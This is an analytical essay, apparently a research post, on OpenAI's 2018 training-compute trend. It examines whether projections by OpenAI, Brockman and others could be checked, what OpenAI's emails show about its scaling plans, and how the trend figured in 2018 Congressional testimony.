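A better way to compare compute with ability has emerged since 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method that puts models and tests on a single scale, even when the models were evaluated on different tests. The method makes no assumption about how ability grows with time or training compute, so any relationship it shows between ability and compute comes from the data. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses this method, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

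Epoch AI finds that the best score among models that answer without first reasoning at length rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025). Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, first appeared in September 2024, and their best score has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models kept growing fivefold a year throughout, so the same growth in compute came with more than twice the gain in score in the later period.

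The fivefold rate is an average since 2020, so growth may have varied, but compute would have had to grow about 40-fold a year for the old ratio to hold. The record runs of 2025 and 2026 show no sign of growth like that. Individual models also show that compute and ability are only loosely related. Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimates, but scored 147 to GPT-5's 150. DeepSeek-V3 came 21 months after GPT-4 and beat it by seven points with about a sixth of the compute.

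The explanation may still involve compute, though not the kind OpenAI charted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures and noted several changes at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and greater use of computation for each answer, which doesn't count as training compute. The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so progress may have sped up less in other kinds of work. The fourth, in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

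Comparing models from the same family shows more directly what compute does when the algorithms stay the same. Meta trained its three Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so their compute is proportional to their size. The ninefold increase from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the index score by 10 points, while the almost sixfold increase from 70 billion to 405 billion added only 3.5. This looks like diminishing returns, but the scores are uncertain by several points, and adding parameters without adding text is an inefficient way to use compute. Whitfill and colleagues also saw gains in time horizon level off among the largest models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Adjusting for this inefficiency brought the relationship between compute and time horizon closer to a power law.

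Whitfill and colleagues use that relationship to make a modern version of Garfinkel's forecast. In their model, ability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves through experiments, which also take compute. Slower growth in compute therefore slows efficiency gains too, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than if the simple trend continued.

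METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts a milder slowdown, in which more investment in algorithms partly compensates for limits on compute. The disagreement is about whether better algorithms can replace compute or need more of it for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume the latter, though they call this contestable. They also assume that time horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, but Epoch AI finds that the growth sped up by about 40% in October 2024. If this happened without a matching rise in research compute, ability can grow faster than their model allows, and the delays they project are probably too long.

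## Whether the projections could be checked, and who acted on them

A projection can be checked if it specifies a quantity, a threshold, a date, and a public way to tell whether the quantity passed the threshold by that date. "Training compute will keep growing quickly" specifies only the quantity. A checkable version from mid-2018 might have read, "By the end of 2019, a developer will publish a training run of more than 10,000 petaflop/s-days, counted by OpenAI's method." Anyone who trusted the trend should have been willing to bet on that prediction, but no developer published such a run by the deadline.

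The 2018 post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez gives no probability that the trend would continue and no date for checking whether it had. Hernandez was unusually well placed to write a forecast that could be checked, because before joining OpenAI he had run prediction training at the streaming company Twitch and advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on attaching forecasts to its grants. In 2020 he told Koehler and colleagues that people who think AI progress is fast should describe in advance what would convince them it was slow.

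### The statements of 2018 and 2019

| Statement | Date | Threshold | Could it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2018: "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term" | None | None | No |
| Brockman, June 2018: the doubling every 3.5 months will continue for five years | June 2023 | About 125,000-fold growth, from his battery comparison | Yes |
| Carey, July 2018: the trend can last 3.5 to 10 years at most | 2028 at the latest | A doubling every 3.5 months | Only if the trend lasts too long |
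| Garfinkel, December 2018: if compute drives progress, progress will slow fairly soon | None | None | No |
| *On AI and Compute*, 2019: a $700 million run, if the trend holds | Late 2019 | About 10^25 FLOP | Only the "if" could |
| *On AI and Compute*, 2019: a run of the same size, even if growth slows | Early 2024 | About 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| OpenAI's addendum, November 2019: "very uncertain about the future of compute usage" | None | None | No |

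Later events can't prove OpenAI's May 2018 sentence wrong, because it concerns how confident people should be. Even if the trend had stopped the next day, it might still have been a mistake to feel sure beforehand that it would stop. The addendum is more cautious, but it also contains no prediction that a later reader could check against the facts.

Brockman's spoken forecast is the only OpenAI forecast in the table that could be clearly proved wrong. It proved too high by a factor of about a thousand. He didn't specify whether to count from AlphaGo Zero or from the fitted line, or how large a shortfall would matter, but the miss was so large that neither omission changes the conclusion.

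Carey's upper bound would be wrong only if the trend outlasted it. A trend that ended in 2018 would fit the bound as well as one that lasted until 2027, so Carey deserves little credit for the bound having held. This is a minor criticism, since Carey set out to find only an upper bound. Checking Garfinkel's projected slowdown would have required an agreed measure of AI progress, which nobody had in 2018.

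The $700 million run comes from a footnote. Its size is the post's preferred estimate for 18 years of brain computation, rounded up to 10^25 operations. AlphaGo Zero had used roughly a hundredth as much in October 2017, so at tenfold growth a year a run of this size was due two years later. For the price, the author multiplied AlphaZero's cost by 100 and assumed that computing costs halve every four years. The result fits a starting cost of $10 million, which was Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero:

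$10 million × 100 / √2 ≈ $707 million

The estimate rises to $2 billion or $3 billion if a single project has to pay for all the hardware. No such run appeared, and GPT-3, the next known record, cost a few million dollars in 2020. But the author had assumed, "for lack of good data", that the trend was holding, so the failed projection is evidence against that assumption rather than the arithmetic.

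The post also forecast a run that size within five years even if growth slowed, and this came true with GPT-4. This forecast is easy to overlook, but it is better than the other one because it has a date and a threshold and doesn't depend on the trend continuing.

Forecasting platforms, where people put probabilities on questions with fixed deadlines, would have been a natural place to test the trend. Instead, Lyzhov, Sevilla and colleagues, and Epoch AI later tested it with compute estimates they had made or collected themselves. Without a question posed in advance, they could choose the starting point and the systems to include, and those choices changed the answer a good deal.

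### What a check requires

Both of OpenAI's counting methods depend on developers publishing either the architecture and the amount of training or the chips and the training time. Even in 2018 this information was incomplete, and OpenAI wrote that some papers left out details their authors could not reveal publicly. OpenAI could ask authors to confirm its estimates, but few readers could. AI Impacts reproduced the trend but stated that it had not verified the calculations.

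A single published run can confirm a claim about the world's largest training run, but the claim is especially hard to refute because developers may not have published their largest runs. In March 2019, *On AI and Compute* said it was unclear whether the trend had continued over the previous year and asked for information about newer projects.

Brockman's forecast avoids this difficulty because it was so extreme that no company could have hidden the training run it predicted. A run with 125,000 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero would have used about 230 million petaflop/s-days. At Lohn and Musser's early 2022 figure of $450 per petaflop/s-day, it would have cost about $100 billion.

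Brockman's main recommendation to Congress in June 2018 was to measure progress in AI. But when a member asked about espionage, he said that AI had grown out of a few academic labs and that its researchers were used to publishing nearly everything. As systems became more powerful, he said, some things would be too dangerous to share. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, he called this "a new muscle that's being built" and said each company was deciding for itself.

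OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had thought it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, according to Wink's (2025) notes on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. OpenAI still published GPT-3's size, training data and compute in 2020, but in March 2023 it withheld GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Other leading developers also began to publish less, so later checks of the trend depend on outside estimates.

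Outside estimates of training compute are good enough for coarse questions. *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months*, which Human Progress reposted from the statistics site Our World in Data, puts Gemini Ultra's training compute at 100 million times that of AlexNet, from 11 years earlier. That is 26.6 doublings in about 135 months, or one every 5.1 months. If the estimate for Gemini Ultra were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the doubling time would still be between 4.8 and 5.4 months, which rules out a 3.4-month doubling time for the whole period. Outside estimates are much less useful for judging whether one developer's newest model is larger than another's, because an error of a factor of three could reverse the answer.

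### OpenAI's plans before the chart

The best evidence of whether OpenAI acted on the trend comes from emails of the time. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in February 2018, later sued the company over its turn to profit. OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing some of its correspondence with him. It chose the emails and blacked out parts of them, and its purpose was to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too. A reason for training language models could easily be missing from such a selection. (Musk lost. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims.)

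In June 2017, eleven months before OpenAI published its chart, Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He explained that a large cluster had until recently only helped researchers run more experiments at once, but they could now combine hundreds of chips on one experiment 100 times bigger than a single machine could handle in a similar time. He said OpenAI would need ten times as many GPUs within a month or two.

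A month later, Sutskever saw "good reason to believe" that hardware for deep learning would speed up tenfold a year for four to five years. His forecast closely resembles the later trend, and both the rate and the period are close to what Brockman told Congress the next summer. But Sutskever expected the speed-up to come from new, highly parallel chips, whereas OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that developers had mainly been paying to use more chips.

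The email then sets out a budget based on the forecast. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The hardware would cost up to $12 million, and running it for a year would cost $5 million to $6 million. After that, OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially each year, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He gave no growth rate for the spending. Starting from $12 million, it would reach $10 billion a year in just under three years if it rose tenfold annually, and in about ten years if it doubled annually. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone.

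Sutskever's private forecasts were easier to check than anything in the 2018 post. He expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI systems would consistently win programming competitions. Neither had happened by July 2020.

Language models hardly feature in these plans. Sutskever expected convincing chatbots within three years, but he wanted the chips for Dota 2 and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. He thought researchers would find the algorithm for AGI by having programs compete with one another in simulations. In January 2018, Brockman proposed custom chips and a "massive AI data center" within three years. He too named self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, as the credible route to AGI.

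### Language and the trend after May 2018

After OpenAI published the chart, Brockman often mentioned it alongside language models. In an interview with VentureBeat just before the June hearing, he discussed data, compute and algorithms in that order. He cited OpenAI's first GPT, which learned from unlabelled books, as an example of progress on data, then gave the compute trend as a separate point. He followed the same order before Congress, where he mentioned a network that had learned by reading 7,000 books.

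He came closer to connecting the two in a conference talk that the organiser later promoted. The abstract (O'Reilly, 2018) lists OpenAI's results in robotics, Dota 2 and "unprecedented language understanding", attributes all three to simple ideas combined with large amounts of computation, and says that this "echoes" the 3.5-month doubling. It presents the trend as an explanation for what OpenAI had already done and contains no plan to train larger language models.

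By December 2018 language had become a priority. Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on it and that he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot the next year. He also mentioned a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and said the company had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. He didn't bring up the training-compute trend. Musk answered "Sounds good", but nine days later he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

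No available document from the time gives the compute trend as a reason for training larger language models. For GPT-3, the recorded reason is Kaplan and McCandlish's prediction that a giant language model would keep improving. The trend may still have influenced people at OpenAI, but that is an inference from Amodei's work on both the trend and GPT-3.

### The company and its investor in 2019

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take money from investors. It capped their returns at 100 times their investment, according to *OpenAI under fire*, a summary of Hao's critical profile in *MIT Technology Review*. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

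OpenAI says it made the change because of the cost of compute. In a later account, it writes that it realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of compute and billions of dollars a year. OpenAI wrote that account during a lawsuit, which is a reason for some suspicion, but Sutskever's email of July 2017 supports most of it, including the calculation of how much hardware AGI might need. So almost a year before it published the chart, OpenAI already believed that it had to scale up. The chart can at most have strengthened that belief or helped to persuade other people.

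Brockman's testimony at the 2026 trial points to Dota 2 instead. Lawler and Lopatto (2026) quote him as saying that the first bot trained on 16 processor cores, that the team doubled the number every week, and that the bot kept getting twice as good. He may remember the progress as neater than it was, and "twice as good" is hard to define for a video game. But the numbers are plausible. Six weekly doublings take 16 cores to 1,024, and Sutskever reported in June 2017 that every Dota experiment was using more than 1,000 cores and that adding computing power was improving the results. If OpenAI's leaders came to believe in scale through their own experiment, they had less need of a chart of other people's experiments to convince them.

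There is little evidence about what persuaded Microsoft to invest in OpenAI. According to Wink's summary of Hao's book, a demonstration of GPT-2 was enough for Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, to approve the investment. This suggests that he responded to what a language model could do and not to how fast compute was growing, but the evidence is weak because it is a summary of a journalist's account of a private meeting.

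Microsoft's $1 billion was a large sum for a research laboratory, but it would have paid for fewer than two of the $700 million runs that *On AI and Compute* projected for late 2019. OpenAI planned to spend the money within five years, and possibly much faster. Altman seems to have understood that it would not last. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*, reports that Altman made the title's prediction in October 2019, adding "probably". For comparison, the charity United Way says it raises $4.6 billion every year.

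Hao's book also describes something like a decision to follow the trend. According to Wink, OpenAI had an "OpenAI Law", comparable to Moore's law, which it wanted to follow "maniacally" and which later developed into the scaling laws. This is the most direct claim that the company acted on the trend, but it comes from Hao's later interviews, and the phrase "OpenAI Law" does not appear in any of the published emails.

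### The exchange in Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress and advises it, had just reported on AI. At the June 2018 hearing, its chief scientist, Tim Persons, testified that general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". Brockman told legislators he thought it might come sooner, and Representative Daniel Lipinski asked him whether the GAO had missed something.

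Brockman said he didn't know the report well enough to comment on it, and cited the compute trend instead. He expected growth of about ten orders of magnitude over the decade, which is consistent with multiplying the past growth by his five-year forecast (4 × 10^10). He said that while the hardware growth lasted, "we're in a fog" and nobody could rule AGI out, but he did not conclude that it was near.

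Persons agreed that computing power was growing exponentially, but replied that many experts were mildly skeptical about how soon general AI would arrive, because human intelligence is hard to imitate and nobody has defined it well. The two witnesses therefore disagreed about what compute would achieve, a question the trend could not settle. Lipinski had little time left and moved on to jobs.

Two other members discussed the trend. Elizabeth Esty said it made Moore's law "look puny", then asked about diversity among AI researchers and whether the field needed ethics centres. Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, had used neural networks in the 1990s and had recently worked through a tutorial on modern ones. He found the algorithms fairly similar but the difference in computing power "breathtaking", and concluded that AI would leap forward even without brilliant new ideas.

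Foster also used this to argue that Congress should revive the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body it had stopped funding in the 1990s. The GAO had consulted its experts about a year before the hearing, and Foster thought opinions on AI went out of date faster than that. If he had the dates right, those experts gave their views before OpenAI published its analysis. His argument depended only on AI changing quickly, so a doubling time of six months would have supported it nearly as well.

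The trend had little visible effect on legislation. Barbara Comstock, the subcommittee's chair, announced a bill directing NIST, the government's standards institute, to support AI development, but she did so in her opening statement, before Brockman spoke. Brockman asked for measurement, public competitions and shared test environments, and saw no need for a new agency.

### Reasons for funding and reasons for restraint

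Brockman raised one consequence of the trend that didn't depend on a forecast. He told the hearing that OpenAI's latest Dota 2 result had needed roughly 10,000 machines, and that universities would struggle to get access to anything similar. OpenAI's 2019 addendum responded to this problem by recommending that governments consider more funding for academic AI research. In 2020, Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that he wanted academics "to have particle accelerators too". He worried that companies and universities would come to study different things, and that academics would no longer be able to verify what companies found. He also expected chip makers to find the chart useful as proof of demand to show investors.

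In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues cited the same 300,000-fold increase as a reason for restraint. They objected that such large computations emitted carbon and were too expensive for many students and academics. They proposed that researchers judge new methods by efficiency as well as accuracy, and report how many operations each result required and how much it cost.

These critics and the advocates of funding had a stronger case than the forecasters because they relied on growth that had already happened. A university that couldn't afford to train AlphaGo Zero in 2017 was no better off if nobody set a new compute record for the next two years. The reporting that Schwartz and colleagues asked for would also have made the projections much easier to check.

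### A forecast by a company that trained record models

At the hearing, Brockman presented OpenAI as an observer. He told Representative Randy Weber that he didn't think "we have much ability to change the timeline to this technology", and that OpenAI's approach was to look at the trends and work out what would be possible when. The day before, OpenAI had announced a Dota 2 system that was one of the largest training projects in the world. A year earlier, Sutskever had written that OpenAI would have to raise its hardware spending exponentially. Brockman's forecast to Congress was therefore partly a forecast of what OpenAI meant to do, but he didn't mention those spending plans in his testimony.

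OpenAI was looking for money to do what it was predicting, which affects how much weight its forecast deserved. A company that intends to train very large models knows things that outsiders don't, such as its budget and which chips it expects to buy. It also has an interest in being believed, because investors are more likely to fund a huge computing budget if they think everyone else's is about to grow too. There is no sign that OpenAI distorted its measurement of past training compute for this purpose, and larger datasets roughly confirm the measurement for the years it covered, but the forecast had no such check.

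Moore's law was also both a forecast and a plan, since chip makers planned their products around it and so helped to keep it true. OpenAI did much less to keep its own training-compute trend going. It had as much influence over the outcome as any developer, because it trained both GPT-3 and GPT-4, which set the known compute records in 2020 and 2023. To match the trend counted from AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 would have needed about a million petaflop/s-days. At Lohn and Musser's price, the run would have cost $450 million, nearly half of Microsoft's investment. OpenAI spent about a hundredth of that on GPT-3's final run.
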